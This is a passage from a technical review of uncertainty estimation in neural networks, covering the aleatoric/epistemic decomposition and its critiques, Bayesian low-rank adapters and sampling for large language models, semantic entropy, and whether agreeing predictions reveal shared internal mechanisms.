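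The objection to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to answer. Before training, a model has no information about how noisy the labels are. If total and epistemic uncertainty share a scale and both start at their maximum, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, whatever the true noise. Mutual information avoids this only by starting low, and the 0.72 bits in the first row are then a guess about noise that could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles and Laplace approximations on increasing fractions of two image datasets. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training data grew.

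The choice of approximation also affected the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. After training on rectangles, both methods gave higher uncertainty for irregular polygons. Nearly all of the increase was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, while the ensemble raised both parts. The Laplace total was about five times the ensemble's.

### What a handful of networks can report

Even a perfect formula is limited by the small number of networks available. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty N networks can produce. If every network is certain of its prediction, the aleatoric part is zero and the total depends only on how the votes split. With five networks and two classes, the votes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the total can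 only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits.

The main step of their proof starts from two networks that both hedge. One can shift a little probability so that the two move apart while their average stays the same. Entropy is concave, so their average entropy falls. Repeating this leaves at most one network hedging, and that arrangement has the smallest aleatoric part for a given total. When all the other networks are certain of one class and the last gives probability s to another,

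$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{h(s)}{N},\qquad \text{total}=h\!\left(\frac{s}{N}\right),$$

where h(s) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities s and 1 − s. With ten networks and s = 0.01, the aleatoric part is 0.0081 bits and the epistemic part 0.0033. Ten networks with that little aleatoric uncertainty can't report more epistemic uncertainty unless at least one of them is nearly certain of the other class. The unreachable combinations all have an aleatoric part below 1/N bits, which is 0.5 bits for two networks and 0.1 for ten. The proof covers two classes. For more, the shape of the boundary is a conjecture that simulations support.

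Epistemic collapse is the tendency of reported epistemic uncertainty to shrink as networks get larger, even with the same training data. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and when predictions are nearly certain, the possible combinations of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have a smaller epistemic part than aleatoric part. Christensen and colleagues present this limit as one of several causes of the collapse, and they take the growing confidence as given. They trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights and held out three classes as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, both uncertainties fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%. Detection of the held-out classes still improved, so a drop in epistemic uncertainty does not by itself make it less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share.

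*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes a different cause of the collapse in epistemic uncertainty. A large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. If each large network averages k smaller ones with independent errors, the variance between the large networks is 1/k of the variance between the small ones. On this account, the disagreement remains inside each large network, where comparing the large networks' outputs can't detect it. Kirsch found the collapse in purpose-built ensembles of ensembles and in wider networks of several kinds, and recovered epistemic uncertainty by extracting varied sub-networks from large models.

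Long training can have a similar effect. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2025), the members of ensembles with 100 separate last layers on a shared body started out varied, but in some runs they became practically the same model. This may have contributed to the poor detection score of this type of ensemble in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

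### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of total uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a very small example that this definition and mutual information contradict each other.

Suppose a learner must predict labels at two inputs, but all its training data come from the first, where each label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit J, also a fair coin flip, fixes the label at the second input. The training data carry no information about J, so the learner's uncertainty about the second label stays at 1 bit however many examples it sees. All of that uncertainty is mutual information between the label and J, so it counts as epistemic under the mutual-information formula. It does not fit the definition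 of epistemic uncertainty as what more training data would reduce, even though a single observation at the second input would remove it completely.

The always-black pixel was another example, because more images with a black corner never reduce the uncertainty about the unused weight. A little overlap between the places does not reduce uncertainty much either. If the label at the second place matches J 90% of the time and one training example in a million comes from there, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780,000 training examples.

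Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data one can collect, and splits uncertainty three ways: aleatoric, reducible by more of the same data, and reducible only by data from elsewhere. The paper also gives an exact value for an extra observation Z when the aim is to predict a label Y:

$$\text{reduction}=I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y,D).$$

The second term can outweigh the first, so data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Let J and Y be independent fair coin flips, and let Z show only whether they match. Before seeing Z, knowing J would not help the learner predict Y. After seeing Z, knowing J would determine Y exactly, so the mutual information between J and Y rises from 0 to 1 bit.

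This objection applies to the concept of epistemic uncertainty, at least as textbooks define it, but mutual information still measures the value of knowing J. One defence is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because one must then specify the data, and that common practice still assumes more data of the same kind. That reply is fair to anyone who validates a measure by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, but less fair to active learning that can request a label for the exact input in question, since that label would solve the problem in the example. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) goes further, arguing that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty directly contradict each other.

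### Disagreement that training removes or creates

Young makes a separate argument about how ensembles approximate epistemic uncertainty. In one setting, networks train on many problems drawn from the prior, so their training does include labels from the second place, but J differs from problem to problem. The best single prediction there is 0.5. Well-trained members all learn it, so their disagreement vanishes. In the version with 90% agreement, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits, while the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 as training grew 3,000-fold.

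A deep ensemble normally trains on one data set, which calls for a different calculation. Take a linear model with more weights than examples, noiseless labels and no weight decay. The data leave some directions in weight space untouched, and along those each member keeps its random starting values. If P projects an input x onto the untouched directions, α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ that of the prior, then

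$$\text{ensemble variance}=\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2,\qquad \text{posterior variance}=\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2 .$$

With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is 1% of the correct one. The two formulas differ by the same factor for every input, so in this model the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by epistemic uncertainty. It would work well for flagging uncertain inputs but poorly for estimating probabilities. Young takes the gap in variance to show that disagreement follows the training procedure and not the epistemic term, which is true of the size of the disagreement but not of the ranking.

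### Uncertainty about weights that predictions do not share

In the coin example, predictions stay uncertain however much training data there is. Rügamer studies the reverse case, in which the data determine the function but the weights stay uncertain. The trace of the posterior covariance, the sum of the variances of all the weights, measures this uncertainty. In tests with a small ReLU network of exactly the right size, the trace stayed constant as the training set grew from 64 to 16,384 examples, while the predictions converged on the true function. The variance disappeared within any one ordering of the hidden units.

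Surplus units add the continuous range of splits described earlier. If two units in a network with five inputs together compute what one could, each unit's share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, regardless of the amount of data.

Uncertainty about the ordering of a network's units doesn't affect its predictions, so it rightly adds nothing to the mutual information between label and weights. It is evidence against the idea that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with data, but only if that term means uncertainty about the weights. It also makes the spread of the weights a poor diagnostic. Rügamer found that a sampling chain seldom moves to another ordering of the units, so one chain will show much less weight uncertainty than ten chains that make the same predictions.

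Weight spread and predictive uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, trained graph networks, which process a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict chemical properties. An ordinary network turned each molecule into 64 features z_i, and a final layer with mean-field weights turned those into a prediction. More data lowered the predictive uncertainty, as one would expect. But the average standard deviation of the final weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the data to 0.11 with 20%. Ignoring the bias term, the variance due to the weights is

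$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\sum_i z_i^2\sigma_i^2,$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of weight i. Training shifted the features towards weights with small σ_i. For instance, two features of size 1 with σ = 0.05 each give a variance of 0.005. If the features change to 1 and 0.1, and the standard deviations to 0.02 and 0.2, the average standard deviation rises to 0.11 and the variance falls to 0.0008.

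Choi and colleagues tested this explanation with penalties that disrupted the alignment. Predictive uncertainty rose, but accuracy fell too, so other damage may account for part of the rise. The broadening may also be weak evidence about exact posteriors. In a mean-field approximation, the distribution of a weight that the network hardly uses drifts back to its prior, which here had a standard deviation of 1. The features also changed with the amount of data, so the final weights did not keep the same meaning. In the paper's last experiment, rewarding alignment during training lowered the reported uncertainty without changing accuracy. The lower estimates followed the density of the training data more closely, but a developer can evidently tune the size of this uncertainty without changing how much the model has learned.

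### Deriving the measure from a loss

Defenders of the distinction say that the critics have found faults in particular formulas. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, quote Sale and others, who call the alleged failures "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Their own proposal is to stop arguing over axioms, choose a loss and let the measure follow from it. For any strictly proper loss, meaning one that only an honest forecast minimizes, they split the expected loss of the true distribution, judged by the models' own beliefs, into three terms:

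$$\underbrace{B(\bar q,p)}_{\text{grounding}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[B(q_w,\bar q)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[H(q_w)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}} .$$

Here q_w is the prediction of the network with weights w, q̄ is the average prediction, p is the true distribution, and H and B are the entropy and the measure of distance that correspond to the loss. With log-loss, the disagreement is mutual information. With squared loss, it is the variance of the predictions. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) had proposed computing this variance for each class in response to the criticism of entropy.

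This explains the effect of location in the table. When the predictions vary little around a mean μ, mutual information in nats is roughly their variance divided by 2μ(1 − μ), so for a given variance it grows as μ approaches 0 or 1. Log-loss also penalizes errors more heavily there, and a measure that does the same suits someone who cares about the difference between a risk of 0.001 and one of 0.01. Alamri and colleagues prove that only quadratic losses give a measure that ignores location. One such measure is variance, which is 0.013 for all three ranges of width 0.4. But variance does not resolve the complaint about ignorance, because it is lower for the even spread from 0 to 1 (0.083) than for the split between 0 and 1 (0.25).

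The grounding term captures errors like the husky in snow. Suppose every network gives a set of animals a 0.99 probability of being wolves, but 95% of them are dogs. The disagreement is zero, but the grounding term under log-loss is 4.2 nats. Nobody can compute this term without knowing p, so although the decomposition shows where the missing error belongs, the error can't be detected from predictions alone.

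Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), also start from a decision and its loss, but they would drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how far uncertainty would fall in the long run, and warn that its error can be large. For the supervisor who could run a test before approving an action, the useful quantity was the expected reduction in loss from the test, which one can calculate without calling any of the uncertainty epistemic. In this setting, the distinction is still useful as shorthand for whether more information is worth getting.

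### Testing and repairing the estimates

Most tests of epistemic uncertainty are indirect, such as checking whether it can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) instead took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated the outputs from known priors, so that they could sample the correct posterior. They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected excess loss of the prediction the user gets. Under squared loss, this equals the variance of the correct posterior plus the squared difference between its mean and that prediction. If the correct posterior has mean 10 and variance 4 and the network predicts 13, the epistemic uncertainty is 4 + (13 − 10)² = 13.

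Most of the 17 methods tracked the variance more closely than this target, so they did not capture the bias of their predictions. Two methods that use Gaussian processes came closest to the target, but Gaussian processes also generated some of the test problems, which may have favored these two methods. The results on tabular data may not carry over to images or text.

A more modest repair accepts the ensemble and corrects the balance between the two parts. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it makes every prediction more or less confident together. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. With f_m for the class scores from member m and f̄ for their mean, the corrected prediction is

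$$\bar p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f+c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant c₁ acts as a temperature, and c₂ widens or narrows the spread between members. The user picks the pair of values that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out labelled examples. Suppose there are two classes, and two members score the first class above the second by 1 and 3. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, these gaps become −1 and 5, and the average probability of the first class drops from 0.84 to 0.63. If both members have a gap of 2, the average stays at 0.88.

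On text classification, the method cut the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% compared with earlier calibration methods. Five networks corrected this way could outperform up to 50 calibrated with an ordinary temperature. However, the held-back examples resemble the training data, so they are little help in deciding how much to increase the disagreement between networks on unfamiliar inputs. When every network gives the same wrong answer, c₂ has no effect because the difference it multiplies is zero.

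## Whether Bayesian methods work for large language models

Most of the networks compared so far had between a few hundred weights and tens of millions. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, has billions. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion. One copy of its weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred posterior samples would take up 1.6 terabytes. A full Laplace approximation would need a matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

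The posterior also depends on all the training data, which most users lack because developers rarely release it, even when they publish the weights. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) tested the effect of fitting a Laplace approximation to only some of the data. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts by topic, then estimated the curvature from the computing posts alone. Compared with using all the posts, this inflated the uncertainty almost seven times as much for posts about politics and religion as for posts about computing. Someone who substitutes whatever text is at hand will therefore get low uncertainty on the topics that text happens to cover.

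Researchers usually get around both problems by fixing nearly all the weights and putting a posterior over a small part of the model.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model, that is, to train it further on examples of a particular task. For a weight matrix W₀ with n rows and d columns, the user freezes W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B with n rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. The layer then uses

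$$W=W_0+BA.$$

Together, A and B form the adapter. With n = d = 4,096 and r = 8, W₀ has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536. Toure and Stephens restricted the whole matrix to low rank, whereas an adapter restricts only the change to it, so the model keeps what it learned before.

A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over A and B only, based solely on the fine-tuning examples and with W₀ held fixed. Predictions from sampled adapters can differ where those examples don't settle the answer, but every sample uses the same W₀. If the original model learned something false that the fine-tuning data don't cover, all the samples will probably repeat it.

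*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the main versions. Laplace-LoRA applies the linearized Laplace approximation to an already trained adapter.

BLoB uses variational inference. It learns a mean and a spread for every entry of A and a single value for every entry of B. ScalaBL, also variational, puts the randomness between the two matrices, with one random number for each of the r dimensions:

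$$W=W_0+B\,(A_\mu+A_\sigma\odot\varepsilon)\quad\text{(BLoB)},\qquad W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu+s_\sigma\odot\varepsilon)\,A\quad\text{(ScalaBL)}.$$

The entries of ε are standard normal draws, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the example above, BLoB learns 32,768 spreads for the matrix and ScalaBL learns eight. The method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also works with the r dimensions, switching them on and off at random.

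Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the highest noise level that leaves the loss on the training set almost unchanged. The user chooses how much the loss may change, 0.3% in these tests, and this limit doesn't come from Bayes' rule.

A sampler can also run on A and B while W₀ stays frozen. A hundred sampled adapters for the example matrix contain 6.6 million numbers, less than half as many as W₀, so storage is no longer an obstacle. Sommer and Rügamer list adapters among the networks on which sampling is both needed and feasible. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) develops a Langevin sampler for this use.

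### Adapters against temperature scaling

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned open language models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The table gives the negative log-likelihood in nats, where lower is better. The first column is for four-option science questions. The others are for Winogrande, in which the model chooses between two words to fill a blank in a sentence, with training sets of three sizes. Giving both words equal probability on Winogrande results in a loss of 0.69.

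| Method | Science, 8 billion weights | Winogrande, 4 billion, 160 examples | 640 examples | 10,234 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.83 | 3.43 | 2.79 | 0.47 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.64 | 2.86 | 1.81 | 0.44 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| BLoB | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| ScalaBL | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
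| TFB | 0.58 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 0.47 |

With few examples, the ordinary adapter is very overconfident, and the Bayesian ones are much better calibrated. But temperature scaling achieves most of that improvement by adjusting a single number. With 10,234 examples, there is little left to improve. Laplace-LoRA does well on Winogrande but badly on the science questions, where its calibration error is 0.43 and its accuracy is 88%. It must be underconfident there, because overconfidence of that size would put its average confidence above 100%.

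The comparison gives temperature scaling one unrealistic advantage, a validation set that for Winogrande had 30,164 labelled examples. Someone with only 160 training examples would not have that many more. Fitting the temperature, a single number, takes far fewer, but they would have to come out of the 160. BLoB and ScalaBL don't need a validation set.

These results make some of the larger published gains look less impressive. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report cutting calibration error by up to 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion weights, using about 1.2 times the resources needed to train an ordinary adapter. On the smallest Qwen3 model, temperature scaling alone cut calibration error on the science questions by 77%, from 0.363 to 0.084. Larger models also have less error to correct. With 14 billion weights, the ordinary adapter's calibration error on those questions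 was only 0.057.

The science questions are a poor test of fine-tuning anyway, because it raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks that the original models do badly. In one, the model sees a graph and picks the formula that produced it. Training started from ten labelled examples, and the program repeatedly chose ten more to have labelled. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log-likelihood than the ordinary adapter, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that its few random dimensions limit overfitting, in which case part of the lead comes from better training and not from better choices of what to label. (Samplawski and others also developed ScalaBL, though the strong showing of temperature scaling hardly serves their interest.)

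### Sampling part of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, sampled a much larger part of a model. They froze all of Llama 3 except its last layer, which has 218 million of the 8 billion weights, and trained that layer on science textbooks. They ran ten chains in parallel using a mini-batch version of HMC and took the final weights of each chain as one sample.

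For the test, the researchers removed the last word from each of 100 scientific statements and measured the model's uncertainty about what came next. They repeated this with Samoan translations of the statements, because Samoan was absent from the textbooks. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separated the Samoan statements from the English ones.

| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English |
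|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| One long chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Sampling raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. Two thirds of that gain came from averaging ten models, and the rest from using the epistemic part of the uncertainty. But the loss on English rose from 4.20 to 4.40, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the loss from ordinary fine-tuning varied by 0.14 between random seeds.

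Sommer and Rügamer cite the result as evidence that sampling works at scale. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Duffield and colleagues didn't test ten ordinarily trained copies of the layer. They note that the sampler's added noise becomes very small with a lot of data, so a plain ensemble might have done just as well. A simple language detector can also easily tell Samoan from English. A harder test would use English text on a subject the textbooks leave out.

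Using a single chain to save compute can give misleading uncertainty estimates. The single chain's AUROC of 0.17 is much worse than guessing, because its samples disagreed less about Samoan than about English. Duffield and colleagues think the chain never left one region of the posterior, so its samples were nearly the same model.

### From one word to a whole answer

Every task in the adapter benchmark has a fixed list of possible answers, and the Llama 3 test concerned one word. People mostly use language models to write free text, where the same answer can take many forms. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "The capital is Paris" three times, "It's Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. If we count these as four different answers, their entropy is 1.85 bits, even though nine of the ten responses mean the same thing.

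Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, measures the spread of meanings instead. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compute it as follows:

1. Sample answers to the same question from the model. They use 30.
2. Have a second, smaller language model judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other.
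3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group, and rescale so that the groups' probabilities sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If every answer in the example counts equally, the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

All 30 answers come from one weight setting rather than from a posterior over weights, and they differ only because the program picks each word at random from the model's predicted probabilities. The decomposition used for Bayesian neural networks would count all this uncertainty as aleatoric, yet people use semantic entropy to find gaps in a model's knowledge.

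Tomov and colleagues show why that can work. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers p* to the model's distribution p, so it measures actual error. If a question has one correct answer y*, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=-\log p(y^*).$$

A spread-out prediction gives no answer a high probability, not even the correct one. If no answer gets more than 0.4, the error is at least 1.3 bits. Low entropy usually goes with a small error if the model is usually right when it is confident, but a model can also consistently give a false answer. The main criticism in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) is that most methods for language models measure whether answers agree with one another, so they miss errors that the model repeats every time.

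### Questions with several good answers

If a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle and gives heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, its semantic entropy is high even though all three answers are correct.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula can fix this if it uses only the model's output probabilities. For any prediction over K answers, the true distribution might match the prediction exactly, making the error zero. It might also put all its probability on the answer the model rates least likely. The model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the error would be at least log K. Any formula that uses only the prediction gives the same result in both cases.

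Comparing several models doesn't help either. If three models are each certain of a different component, mutual information is as high as it can be, but their average gives each component a probability of one third, which may be exactly right.

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions that each have several answers, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's subject. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty estimate also has the larger error, so guessing gives 0.5. The single-model rows below are for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights.

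| Estimate | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Small network reading internal activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The estimates are close to chance on MAQA*. They do somewhat better on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimates ranked errors in the wrong order. As models grew from 1 to 27 billion weights, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often don't know any of the answers and scatter their guesses, so for them high entropy still indicates ignorance.

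Most people use models trained further to follow instructions. These models nearly always gave the same answer each time, even to ambiguous questions, which left little spread to measure. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored only 0.76 with the instruction-following version of the same Gemma model.

The last row of the table uses Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which have different designs, so it isn't a direct test of posterior sampling. But the theoretical argument covers mutual information from any source, including sampled adapters.

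If this were a test of usefulness, my larger doubt would be about the target. A model that always answers "heat" is always correct, but it has an error of 1.9 nats because it never answers "fuel" or "oxygen".

Tomov and colleagues therefore show that the estimates fail to track how far a model's answers depart from the frequencies in Wikipedia. This is a separate question from whether the estimates also fail to flag false answers to ambiguous questions, which matters more to most users.

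### Asking the model how sure it is

A simpler approach is to ask the model for a percentage confidence, as in the sulfuric acid test with Bing Chat. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own answer alongside some alternatives it generated and asks whether the answer is true. It then uses the probability the model gives to "true" as the measure of confidence, instead of a stated percentage.

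Grünefeld and colleagues compared P(True) with semantic entropy and with an estimate based on the weights. For the latter, let g be the gradient of the answer's probability p with respect to all the weights. If the weights have covariance Σ, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(p)\approx g^{\top}\Sigma\,g\;\propto\;\lVert g\rVert^2\quad\text{if }\Sigma=\sigma^2 I .$$

The last step assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. This gives a very crude posterior, but it needs no training data and only one extra backward pass. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is p(1 − p). The scores below are AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over four language models.

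| Estimate | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic part (squared gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both parts combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Asking the model worked best on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. It lost its advantage on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, presumably because a model that has learned a misconception also confirms it when asked. The weight-based estimate was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods that sample extra answers. None of these scores is high, and Grünefeld and colleagues say the estimates can't be relied on for individual answers because results varied too much between models.

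Semantic entropy scored 0.55 on TriviaQA here and up to 0.91 in the tests by Tomov and colleagues. The two papers used different models. One tested how well semantic entropy predicts whether an answer is correct, and the other tested how well it ranks questions by the size of the error. Even so, the gap is wide enough that anyone planning to use semantic entropy should test it on their own model first.

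### Where the cost is justified

Temperature scaling is the sensible choice for a task with a fixed list of answers and a few hundred labelled examples available for calibration. It requires one run of the model per prediction, while ten sampled adapters require ten. Samplawski and colleagues also recommend it to anyone who mainly wants calibrated probabilities.

The evidence for Bayesian adapters is strongest when labels are scarce and the original model knows little about the task. Training an adapter typically took 5 to 20 minutes on a single processor, so most of the computation comes from the repeated runs. Nine extra runs matter little to someone choosing which examples to send to a radiologist for labelling, because the radiologist's time costs far more, but they matter a lot to a service that answers millions of questions a day.

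A posterior can also be useful without any extra runs. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for Llama 2, an earlier model with 7 billion weights, on one book after another. After each book, they fitted a Laplace approximation and used it as the prior for the next, which discouraged changes to the weights that the earlier books had determined most precisely. The adapter, which still used a single weight setting for prediction, kept its low loss on the earlier books, whereas with ordinary training that loss rose.

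Semantic entropy and P(True) can be used to check facts in free text without changing the model, and no test described here shows a posterior over weights doing better on long answers. Using parallel chains to flag unfamiliar text looks promising, but the case for using a sampler depends on how it compares with ten ordinary fine-tuned copies, which take about the same compute.

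## Whether predictions reveal how a network computes them

Comparing the predictions of many networks drawn from a posterior can show which features of an input they respond to. It shows much less about the internal computation that produces those predictions, because networks can compute the same function in different ways.

### When shape and colour coincide

If every circle in a training set is red and every square is blue, a network learning to tell circles from squares can fit the data perfectly by following either shape or colour. The two rules conflict only on an unusual picture, such as a red square. If half the posterior samples confidently follow each rule, their predictions for the red square will split, as they did for the unfamiliar dog breed. This disagreement shows that the data didn't determine which rule to use.

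In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on simple drawings in which several features, including colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on drawings in which the features conflicted. There were three labels, so a network that used only colour should match the shape label a third of the time by chance. Two of the three types matched the colour label nearly every time and the shape label almost exactly a third of the time. The third, a ResNet, also relied most on colour but made some use of the other features.

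Colour-following solutions also filled a far larger volume of weight space than the others, so a sampler would probably draw mostly colour-following networks. If these make up 99% of the posterior, there is a 90% chance that ten sampled networks will all follow colour. They will then agree on the red square because they share a shortcut, as the networks did on the husky in snow.

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can also be misread. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), coloured each group differently, and trained ensembles of three networks. On uncoloured zeros, the networks were nearly certain and disagreed almost completely. Ensembles trained without the colours disagreed to varying degrees, and rarely completely. But digit and colour don't conflict in an uncoloured zero, so all three networks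 may have relied on colour and defaulted to different groups when it was missing.

Good test images are also hard to make. A common test gives one object the texture of another to see whether a network classifies the image by shape or by texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. The object no longer looks like a keyboard, so the answer "elephant" is poor evidence that the network prefers texture. Such tests also tend to compare only the two intended labels. If a network gives "carpet" a probability of 0.90, "keyboard" 0.02 and "elephant" 0.01, the test counts it as following shape, although it recognised neither object.

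### Agreement without a shared mechanism

Two networks can compute their predictions differently even if those predictions depend only on colour for every possible picture. One network may compute only colour, while the other computes both colour and shape but gives shape a weight of zero in its last layer. Their outputs are identical, but only the second contains information about shape.

Disagreement also does not show where in the network a rule is computed. Two networks that make different predictions for the red square may share every layer except the last, or may differ from the first layer on. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this for linear networks, where a later layer can offset changes in an earlier one.

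Separately trained language models show the same thing. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs of the small model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the right name, and all ten were between 91% and 99% accurate.

To find which parts carried the answer, the researchers ran a model on two prompts that called for different names. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, from one run into the other and checked whether the answer switched. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the answer switched more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two models, two heads were necessary in four models, and three heads were necessary in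 three models. In the last model, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

The cut-off exaggerates some of these differences, since a head that works 89% of the time doesn't count. But the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one model and on only 23.6% in another. These ten models amount to a deep ensemble, and their similar accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

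He and colleagues also prove how much evidence a claim about mechanism requires. To establish a claim with an error probability of at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. D* is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. The researchers built one network with feedback loops and one without, which have identical outputs at a chosen delay. If an experimenter sets only the inputs and reads only those outputs, D* is zero, and no number of trials can tell the two apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

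### A lookup table and a shared rule

Lžičar (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, gives an example where the difference can be counted exactly. The task is addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2.

A lookup table for addition modulo 5 stores five scores, one per possible answer, for each of the 25 questions a + b. A shared rule stores only five scores in total. It gives answer y the score at position y − a − b (modulo 5), so the correct answer always gets the score at position 0. Both mechanisms can give every correct answer a probability of 0.83 and every wrong answer a probability of 0.04.

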